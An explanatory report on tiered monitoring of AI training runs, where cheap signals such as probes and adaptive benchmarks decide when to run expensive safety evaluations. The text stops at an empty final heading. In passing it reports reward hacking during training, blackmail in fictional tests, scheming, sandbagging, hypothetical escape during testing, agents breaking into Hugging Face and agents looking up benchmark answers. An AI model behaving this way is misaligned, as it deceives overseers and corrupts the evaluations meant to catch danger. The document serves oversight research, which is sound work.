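# Tiered Monitoring of AI Training Runs: Using Cheap Signals to Decide When to Run Expensive Evaluations

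## Checkpoints, cheap signals and costly evaluations

Tiered monitoring is a way of choosing which saved versions of an AI model to test thoroughly during training. The developer computes an inexpensive measurement on every saved version and runs a slow, expensive safety evaluation only on those where the measurement crosses a set value.

### Training runs and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run repeatedly adjusts these weights in response to examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model using methods that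 include supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that the developer can query, train further, or return to when something breaks. Returning to a checkpoint already involves a crude form of tiered monitoring. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes software that monitors the training loss (the model's prediction error) at every iteration and compares its recent trend with two sets of thresholds. If the loss crosses the lower set, the software sends engineers a Slack message. If it crosses the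 stricter set, over a wider window, the software also restarts the job and can roll the run back to its last stable checkpoint. This monitoring is meant to keep the run from diverging, and a healthy loss curve is not evidence that a model is safe.

The number of checkpoints to test grows quickly. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on seven datasets, with three runs of each combination, and measured 13 checkpoints per run. That made 1,092 checkpoints to test, even though the runs were short by industrial standards.

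### Why test before training ends

Developers have concentrated their safety testing just before public release. This is too late for several kinds of harm, according to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and employees can misuse a model before its release. A model with goals its developers never intended could act on them during internal use, or even during training.

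Problems found early are also easier to undo. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff had noticed the model addressing code comments to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. They read these as signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. The company changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint from before these behaviors appeared. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had not detected a tendency to reward hack until late in training. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the Claude 4 models were the first to get a live alignment assessment during training, and several behavioral problems surfaced, including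 a willingness to blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios.

A test of the final model may also miss behavior that was visible partway through training. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a 2026 post from Apollo Research, argues this about scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its intentions or capabilities from its developers. A model that has only just begun to game its training probably has to reason about it in its written chain of thought. Later, length penalties push that reasoning out of the text, and punishment for misbehavior teaches the model when misbehaving is unsafe. The post considers it more likely than not, with acknowledged uncertainty, that scheming would be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect at the end. The argument doesn't apply to bad habits that are easy to elicit, such as using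 slurs, because a test of the final model would reveal them. Tests of intermediate checkpoints can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a developer should pause a training run if an evaluation result is concerning enough. The developer can then study the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model.

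### Capability and propensity

A model can be dangerous in its capabilities or its propensities. A dangerous capability is something harmful that the model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A dangerous propensity is something harmful that it tends to do when it has the ability and the opportunity. Shevlane and colleagues want separate evaluations for each, and suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, i.e., inclined to act against human intentions.

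Models with similar general ability can differ widely in how safely they behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' scores for safe behavior with their LMArena ratings, a common measure of general language ability, and found a correlation of about 0.10, where 1 would mean a perfect relationship and 0 none. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top on ability but among the most prone to unsafe choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less prone to them than most. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which puts models through simulated crimes in a sandbox, found two Claude models nearly identical in how well they executed each turn but far apart in their propensity for harm. Questioning the two models afterwards did not distinguish them, since both refused at high rates under the stronger framing.

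These comparisons are between finished models, and checkpoints of a single run might behave differently. Still, they give a reason to doubt that the same signal can trigger evaluations of both properties. A metric that rises with general ability may be reasonable for deciding when to test hacking skills but nearly useless for deciding when to test honesty.

### Three families of measurement

A behavioral test suite is a set of tasks or prompts on which a person or program scores the model's outputs. It measures the behavior or capability of interest most directly, but a low score can mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Capability tests therefore need elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning to get the model to show its full ability.

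A probe is a small classifier or a fixed direction that reads a property from the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. A probe battery runs several probes on one checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues use seven directions, for traits such as honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, and track how far each checkpoint has drifted from the starting model along each direction.

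Sampling-based complexity estimates describe the weights themselves. The main one, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures a trained model's complexity by how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights around the checkpoint with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. The LLC does not measure danger, so a change in it is at most a hint that the model has reorganized in some way.

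Researchers are interested in internal measurements partly because they distrust behavioral ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that standard behavior-based safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide aims of its own. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raises a milder form of the same worry.

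### Tiered monitoring and its alternatives

Without tiering, a developer can run full evaluations on a fixed schedule or run a single evaluation at the end. The fixed schedule is similar to the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues to run extreme-risk evaluations at regular intervals during training. Its cost grows with the number of checkpoints, and the developer can't detect anything that appears between two evaluations until the next one. A single evaluation at the end costs little but gives no warning during the run.

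Tiered monitoring often measures a signal that takes few resources to collect, and reserves the resource-intensive evaluation for checkpoints where the signal reaches a trigger threshold. Deciding to run that evaluation on a checkpoint is called an escalation. Several bodies have asked for something like this without claiming to have it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests that better automated evaluations and training metrics could identify concerning models before anyone runs resource-intensive assessments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists efficient ways of inferring rare or suppressed capabilities as an open research problem.

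Suppose a training run saves ten checkpoints, one every 100 steps. A cheap signal costs 1 unit per checkpoint, and a full evaluation costs 100. Only checkpoint 8 is dangerous. The full evaluation would find the bad behavior there, but later training happens to suppress it. The signal's readings are, in order, 1, 2, 2, 5, 3, 4, 6, 7, 4 and 3. The developer escalates, meaning it runs the full evaluation, whenever a reading is at or above the threshold.

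| Threshold | Checkpoints flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Lead time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 1 of 1 | 0 of 9 | none | 10 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 steps | 110 |
| 6 | 7, 8 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 9 | 100 steps | 210 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 9 | 400 steps | 510 |

A false negative is a dangerous checkpoint that the signal does not flag, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints it misses. A false positive is a safe checkpoint that the signal flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe checkpoints it flags. Lead time is the number of training steps between the first flag and when the dangerous behavior becomes measurable. For comparison, fully evaluating all ten checkpoints would take 1,000 units and catch the problem, while evaluating only checkpoint 10 would take 100 units and miss it.

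The table correctly counts the flag on checkpoint 7 both as a false positive and as 100 steps of warning. A full evaluation at checkpoint 7 would come back clean because the problem has not yet appeared. Lead time therefore helps only a developer who acts on an unconfirmed flag, for example by evaluating the next few checkpoints regardless of the signal. The 400 steps in the bottom row are even more doubtful, because the signal fell back right after checkpoint 4 and the first flag may have been noise.

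With one dangerous checkpoint, the false negative rate can only be 0 or 100%, so nobody could choose a threshold from this run alone. Choosing one requires calibration, which means fitting the signal and its threshold on runs whose dangerous checkpoints are already known, and then enough other runs to check the result. Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitors on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. They label a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of its scored answers are misaligned, and a different cutoff would change both error rates.

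### Where the idea came from

Two early versions of this idea appeared as posts on LessWrong, an internet forum where AI safety is often discussed. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, observed that the effect of better algorithms and data is harder to measure than computing power, so a new model might overtake the previous best one long before it had used as much computation. He proposed testing more often as training proceeds, at intervals that shorten exponentially after 10^22 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and stopping the run automatically if scores jump. Developers' policies have since tied full evaluations to set increases in compute, though at much wider intervals.

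Hillebrandt also noted that some developers already tested loss during training because it cost almost nothing, while few seemed to test real capabilities, which are harder to measure. He wanted someone to find out whether loss could predict capabilities. He saw that this could be difficult because loss improves early and capabilities lag behind it, so a model can look unremarkable for much of a run. A scoring rule that gives no partial credit can also make gradual progress look like a jump.

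The other post, *Protecting against sudden capability jumps during training*, had a different purpose. It considered a then-hypothetical GPT-6 that suddenly becomes superhuman at hacking and manipulation midway through training. Routine tests, with thousands of queries, code running on virtual machines and humans reading the output, would give such a model many chances to escape before anyone noticed the change. The post therefore proposed testing in phases, starting with tests that give the model almost no contact with the world (at the extreme, only predicting ten tokens) and allowing more contact in later tests. Much of this might require only reordering existing tests and adding an alert for high scores. The post acknowledged that the scheme fails against a model that hides its ability (sandbagging) or one so capable that it escapes during the most constrained test.

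It was a commenter under the post who turned the safety measure into a way of saving money. Tests with little contact are cheaper anyway, the commenter pointed out, so their results can decide whether thorough ones follow. The comment sketched three levels:

1. Very cheap qualifying tests. A model that fails them, and is not sandbagging, is very unlikely to have made a jump.
2. Constrained safety tests, to find out whether the model is already too capable for thorough testing to be safe.
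3. Thorough evaluations.

The first two levels would run all the time. The third would begin once the model passed the qualifying tests, and stop if the second level showed that continuing was unsafe. One person who replied to the comment agreed that constrained tests are cheaper for now, but expected that advantage to shrink because isolating a model could come to require shielded computing clusters and heavy monitoring. Later work on tiering has mostly kept the first and third levels.

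### The argument in four premises

The case for tiered monitoring over a fixed schedule or a single final test can be put as follows.

1. The signal is much cheaper than the evaluation, counting staff time and calibration as well as compute.

2. The signal moves no later than the dangerous property does.

3. Developers can set a threshold with known error rates, and those rates carry over from the calibration runs to the run they are monitoring.

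4. The costly evaluation confirms what the signal flags: it finds the danger when the danger is there and clears the checkpoint when it is not.

Conclusion: a developer who tiers will catch nearly everything that full evaluation of every checkpoint would catch, for a small part of the cost.

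## Behavioral test suites and what they cost at one checkpoint

Tiering is worthwhile only if the evaluation it avoids is expensive, and behavioral test suites vary widely in price. Running one model through an automated benchmark can cost less than $5, while one trial with human participants cost $1.9 million. A short benchmark can therefore serve as the cheap signal that triggers a long assessment by experts.

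### From saved weights to a verdict

Evaluating a checkpoint takes five steps. Running the tasks uses mostly compute, and the other steps also need people.

| Step | Compute | People |
|---|---|---|
| Make the checkpoint testable | A short fine-tuning run, if the model needs one | Choosing the training data, checking that the model now follows instructions |
| Elicit | Trial runs with different prompts, tools and budgets | Designing the prompts and tools, working out why attempts fail |
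| Run the tasks | Most of the total | Setting up the benchmark, fixing crashes |
| Grade | A test program or a second model acting as judge | Writing the scoring rules, checking a sample of grades |
| Review | Models that search the transcripts | Experts deciding what the results mean |

A checkpoint from pre-training is a base model, which continues text instead of following instructions. Asked to find a flaw in a program, it may produce more requests in the same style. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that benchmarks may not be informative before fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, testers can get around this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. They can also measure how well the model predicts the next piece of text in scientific or technical documents (its perplexity). Neither method shows whether the model could carry out a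 task with many steps, which usually requires some instruction training.

Late in post-training, the model's learned refusals hide abilities that an attacker could recover with a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning, so the Forum's list of good practices includes keeping low-refusal versions of a model for testing. Making one for every checkpoint would require a separate fine-tuning run, and developers have not published what that costs. Some are exploring whether they can evaluate one checkpoint thoroughly, then use automated metrics to verify that later versions stay within acceptable bounds. According to the Forum, these techniques are not yet reliable.

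Elicitation can use a lot of compute because a model's score depends on how long it may work. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that models could use on each task. About 8% of the tasks in a suite of narrow hacking exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, this rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours at 50 million. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model's score plateaued within its usual budget. Where extra compute does help, newer models gain more from it than older ones, so a token budget that was more than large enough for the last model may be too small for a checkpoint of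 the next.

Running the tasks is easier to automate. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built shared software for testing agents, which are models that complete tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software reduced the time to set up a single benchmark, which could take someone a week, to hours. Running the tasks on hundreds of virtual machines in parallel cut the running time from weeks to hours.

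Grading a test suite can cost more than running it. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine learning papers and scores the results against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running the agent on all 20 papers at about $8,000. Grading costs $66 per paper with a small judge model and about $830 with a larger one, for a total of $1,320 or about $16,600.

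The last step, review, is easy to skip, but it can overturn a score. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their agents' logs and found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found leaked data in the software around one customer service agent, which invalidated that agent's results after they had paid for the runs.

### Relative, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments

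The Frontier Model Forum describes three levels of assessment for dangerous capabilities.

- **Relative capability assessments** compare a new model with models that the developer has already evaluated. If it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model judged safe to release without safeguards, the developer can infer that it is acceptable too. A model of similar ability can also pass if it will have the same safeguards as its predecessor. Developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the first scores come close to a level of concern. With mostly automated benchmarks, the whole assessment takes days.
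- **Bottleneck assessments** test for a specific ability whose absence, in the view of domain experts, currently stands between an attacker and severe harm. An example is guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. The work may include automated tests, manual tests, technical analysis, expert review and further elicitation. For a model near a threshold of concern, this takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, and longer if something needs investigating.
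- **Threat simulation assessments** act out a large part of a harmful scenario. A typical design gives novices a sequence of laboratory tasks, with or without access to the model, and compares their success rates. The Forum gives no duration for these. It calls them extremely resource intensive and suggests that developers might run them periodically, not for every model.

Developers need not climb these levels in order, and some also use relative assessments during training as leading indicators of a jump in ability.

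The levels differ in what they can measure as well as in price. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares automated tests with red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model, and with human trials. Automated tests are reproducible and have broad coverage, but they poorly represent the back-and-forth of real misuse.

A trial that the research group Active Site ran in mid-2025 shows how much benchmark results can differ from results in the laboratory. According to an organizer's account published by METR (2026), the group randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. There were some signs that the models helped with individual steps, but they had no significant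 effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks. Earlier that year, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial may understate how much the models could help a more practiced user, since 40% of participants never uploaded an image for help with troubleshooting. Still, the result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts, and it is a reason not to treat a high benchmark score as a confirmed danger.

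Nobody could run a trial like this on a checkpoint. It took four people's full attention for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. The organizer proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether developers are still interpreting the benchmarks used on each model correctly. The resource-intensive evaluation in tiered monitoring is therefore likely to be a bottleneck assessment.

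Even two weeks is long compared with the interval between checkpoints, and evaluators sometimes get less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators' time with a model before release ranged from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the specific model, fix faulty tests and rerun them. A hurried evaluation costs less, but evaluators are more likely to clear a checkpoint they shouldn't.

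### Published costs

The best public cost figures are for automated agent benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts (single attempts at a task), covering nine models and nine benchmarks. On average, a rollout cost $1.84 and used roughly 115,000 tokens. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the costs of Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard by benchmark. The median costs of running one agent through each of seven benchmarks add up to about $800.

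*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) gives prices for running more recent models on 555 business software tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 80.7% of them for $4.77, and Claude Opus 5 completed 82.7% for $191. These prices exclude the simulator and the judge. A company choosing a model to deploy could pick Luna for a fortieth of the price, but a developer monitoring a training run has to test the model it is training.

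| Evaluation | Published cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 555 tasks | $4.77 to $191 among models with a metered price | *CRM-Agent-Bench* |
| TAU-bench Airline, 50 customer service tasks | $22 median, $180 maximum | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, 50 software issues | $163 median, $1,600 maximum | Ndzomga |
| GAIA, 165 general assistance tasks | $140 median, $2,829 maximum | Ndzomga |
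| PaperBench, 20 papers | About $9,500, including the small judge | Hugging Face |
| Active Site trial, 153 people | $1.9 million | METR |

Most of the prices for automated benchmarks are what an outside customer would pay. A developer testing its own checkpoint pays only for hardware and electricity, so its cost is probably lower.

However, most of these figures cover a single attempt at each task with a modest token budget. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Raising the token budget matters even more. If a model used 50 million tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks, the number of tasks for which AISI has published token counts, one pass would use 3.9 billion tokens, compared with about 2.5 billion for the entire leaderboard. Individual tasks can be expensive too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports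 that METR let AI models spend up to $10,000 on a single AI research problem.

This cost matters more for small training runs than for large ones. Hugging Face describes Pythia, a family of 16 small open models with 154 checkpoints each, and cites researchers who found that evaluating a model's checkpoints can cost more than pre-training the model. For a frontier model that costs $50 million to $100 million to train, evaluating 100 checkpoints at $800 each would add $80,000, or less than 0.2%. Compute cost alone is therefore a weak reason to tier cheap benchmarks on a large run. The case for tiering is much stronger for evaluations that use many tokens or need experts.

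Public figures on staff time are limited. METR's cost comparison, as The Decoder describes it, assumes $150 an hour for skilled human work. At that rate, the 40-hour week someone might once have spent setting up a benchmark would cost $6,000, about as much as 37 median runs of SWE-bench Verified Mini. Setup is a one-time task, but some elicitation and review have to be repeated at each checkpoint, and developers have not published how many hours these take. There is also no public price for a complete bottleneck assessment.

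An August 2026 investigation gives some idea of what careful review can involve. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation also used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Few checkpoints would need a review this thorough, but the example shows that review is not necessarily cheap even when AI reads the transcripts.

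Building a suite is a separate, one-time expense. METR reports in its account of the Active Site trial that the biology benchmark LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million to build and that VCT, a virology test, cost an estimated $0.4 million. A developer can reuse these on every checkpoint, though new models tend to beat such benchmarks within months.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

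(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Using Ndzomga's median costs per task, a clean result costs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | At $0.44 per trial (TAU-bench) | At $3.26 per trial (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $132 | $978 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $1,320 | $9,780 |
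| 0.01% | 30,000 | $13,200 | $97,800 |

Each checkpoint needs its own trials, because training may have changed the failure rate since the last one. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials would no longer rule out a rate of 1.5%. Less demanding standards need far fewer trials. For example, about 50 answers without a failure can rule out the 6% rate that Nghiem and colleagues use as their cutoff.

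The rule also applies to capabilities, with successes counted instead of failures. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a hacking task, the rule puts its success rate below about 1%.

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent draws from the situations of interest, which is rarely exactly true. Six attempts at each of 50 tasks make 300 trials, but if the model fails only on a kind of task that the suite lacks, more attempts at the same tasks won't reveal the failure. Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave better in the test than elsewhere, and running more trials doesn't correct for that.

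Grading errors are a more practical problem. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts and the true failure rate is 0.1%, 3,000 trials would produce about 3 real failures and 30 false alarms, and someone would have to read all 33. If the judge also misses a fifth of real failures, ruling out a 0.1% failure rate takes 3,750 trials instead of 3,000.

### Testing with fewer items

Many benchmark questions reveal little about a given model because they are far too easy or far too hard for it. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts a number on this. It models the chance that a test taker with ability θ gets an item right as

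P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a, its discrimination, is how sharply the item separates weaker test takers from stronger ones. The information an item gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the chance of a right answer is one half.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this to choose questions separately for each checkpoint. The method first estimates a and b for every question from the results of 102 existing models. It then gives the checkpoint a question, updates the estimate of its ability, picks the most informative question left, and repeats until the budget runs out. The next question is harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

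The researchers tested the method on the pre-training runs of six open models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each. On the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, it gave steadier and more valid results than random sampling while using a fiftieth as many items. Averaged over six benchmarks, 50 items chosen by the method produced a smoother curve across checkpoints than 500 random ones. Smoothness matters for a trigger because a noisy score will sometimes cross a threshold by chance. The method can also stop once its estimate is precise enough, which for one model took around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway.

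Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same approach to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, 6 of the 5,694 prompts were enough to rank models almost as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.91. Adaptive selection helped more on some benchmarks than on others. About 50 random prompts did nearly as well on AIR-Bench. Random selection matched the adaptive method on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it reached a correlation of 0.9 with fewer items. All six benchmarks use one-shot prompts.

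Savings are smaller for agent evaluations. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The shorter suites still ranked agents well, with average correlations of at least 0.9 for the best selection method under each kind of test. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much worse, particularly for agents running on unfamiliar software. The shorter suites can therefore be used for a relative capability assessment, which mainly has to establish whether the new model is ahead of an old one, but not for a trigger threshold set at a particular score.

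These methods are worst at measuring rare behaviors, because they save money by leaving out items on which models hardly differ. If a model responds safely to a prompt 99.9% of the time, P(1 − P) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a prompt it responds to safely half the time. At equal discrimination, the rare-failure prompt provides about 1/250 as much information, so the adaptive method will almost never choose it. When building fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose variance across models is 0.01 or less. With at most 82 models per benchmark, this removes exactly the prompts on which every model got the same verdict, including any that no model has yet failed. If a new checkpoint is the first to fail one of those prompts, the reduced benchmark will miss the failure.

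Dangerous capabilities pose a similar problem among the hardest tasks. Ndzomga's filter drops tasks that few agents have solved, which in a hacking suite are likely to be the most worrying. Fluid Benchmarking keeps such tasks, but it assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no earlier model answered correctly. It therefore can't distinguish a checkpoint slightly better than all previous models from one that is far better. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item estimates regularly as new models appear.

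The number of trials also limits what a suite can show. Six safe answers to randomly chosen prompts are still compatible with a failure rate of 39%. A developer could use an adaptive suite to track general ability at every checkpoint, but ruling out rare failures also requires a large random sample, at the full price per trial.

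## Probe batteries and what they cost at one checkpoint

Most of the compute in a test suite goes to generating text. A probe can avoid this by reading the model's activations while the model processes the prompt, so a finished probe takes very little compute to run. Building the probe and checking that it still works after the model is trained further take more resources.

### From activations to a score

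A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192. People building a probe usually pick one layer and reduce the prompt to a single vector x, either by taking the last token's vector or by averaging the vectors of several tokens.

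A logistic probe learns from labeled examples, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless. It multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds the results and an offset b, and converts the total into a probability:

score = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training sets w and b to minimize the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one.

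The other method needs no training. It subtracts the average activation on examples without the property from the average on examples with it, and scales the result to length 1:

d = (mean₊ − mean₋) / |mean₊ − mean₋|

score = d · x

The examples can come from contrasting prompts. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy, are built this way. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite. A second model judges the answers, and the researchers average the activations over those that are coherent and show what the prompt asked for. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the whole process can start from a plain-language description of the trait. Nghiem and colleagues avoid generating and judging answers by reading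 the activation at the end of the prompt. For each trait, they pair ten system prompts, five on each side, with 30 questions, giving 300 activations.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives d = (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt with activation (4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. The two averages score 6.4 and 1.4, and the probe flags the new prompt because its score is just above their midpoint of 3.9.

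A logistic probe for the same examples might have w = (1, 1) and b = −5.5. The new prompt then scores 0.5, a probability of 62%. The probe's direction differs by about 8° from the difference of means, which depends only on the class averages. Within each class, one number rises as the other falls, and these logistic weights cancel out that variation.

### Building costs and running costs

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published figures on the time and money needed to build a probe. Generating about 8,000 training examples with GPT-4o took around three hours. Training a probe took up to two hours on one A100, after the activations had been computed on two H100s. Computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments and the larger models fine-tuned for comparison.

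Staff time is harder to estimate. McKenzie and colleagues had to filter out examples whose labels could be guessed from single words, check GPT-4o's labels by hand, and choose a layer by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). That choice can be unstable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts were left out of training. A battery multiplies this work because each property needs its own examples and validation.

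Running a probe adds very little to the model's own computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.3-70B performs about 140 billion operations per token, and that their most accurate type of probe adds 16,384. At that rate, a thousand probes would add about 0.01%. The number of probes in a battery therefore has little effect on the computation needed to run it, though it greatly affects the resources needed to build it.

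Probing a deployed model requires no extra runs because the model is already answering users, but a developer monitoring checkpoints usually has to run a fixed set of prompts through each one. Nghiem and colleagues use 115 prompts. If these average 100 tokens, one reading takes 11,500 tokens, a tenth of what an average agent rollout used on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reinforcement learning already generates text at every step, so a developer could read activations from that without running the model again, but the text would differ from one checkpoint to the next.

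Some probes need labels that take a lot of compute to produce. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that predict whether a checkpoint will solve a given problem. A full evaluation of a 7-billion-parameter base model on six benchmarks took 0.78 hours, and the probe took 0.05. For a reasoning model that writes long answers, the probe was 232 times faster. But to label the training data, the researchers had to sample eight answers to each of about 29,500 problems. A linear probe also predicted poorly, with an AUC of 0.58, while a small transformer that reads every layer reached 0.79. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

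### Probes against language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with the usual alternative, having another language model read the conversation. They wanted to detect high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B with synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and deliberately provocative prompts. The language models used for comparison had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some were only prompted to classify the conversation, and others were fine-tuned on the same synthetic data.

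The best type of probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had an average AUC of 0.916. This was comparable to monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the probe used roughly a millionth of the compute, not counting training or the compute needed to produce the activations. The prompted 70-billion-parameter model did better, although the paper gives its score as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The gap was clearer when only 1% of low-stakes conversations were flagged. At that threshold, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

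The probe improved noticeably when researchers added as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where it would be used, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted model. Its mistakes often came from the wording of a message. It scored a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

They also had the probe score every conversation and a larger language model review the uncertain ones, which were those with scores closest to the median. The final score for each reviewed conversation was the average of the probe's score and the reviewer's. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the reviewer, reviewing 40% of conversations gave the same accuracy as reviewing them all. Most reviewers that were weaker than the probe still improved the result, which suggests that they and the probe make different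 mistakes. No combination beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model alone.

Google DeepMind has deployed a similar system for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting attempts to get help with cyberattacks. The probe's score decides a case if it is very low or very high, and a language model decides the rest. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team redesigned them.

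Both systems sort conversations with a fixed model. Tiered monitoring instead runs the same prompts on each new checkpoint, so a probe for harmful requests is of limited use as a trigger, because a harmful prompt is just as harmful at the next checkpoint. A trigger needs probes for properties of the model, such as honesty, with scores that are comparable across checkpoints.

### Why a probe goes stale

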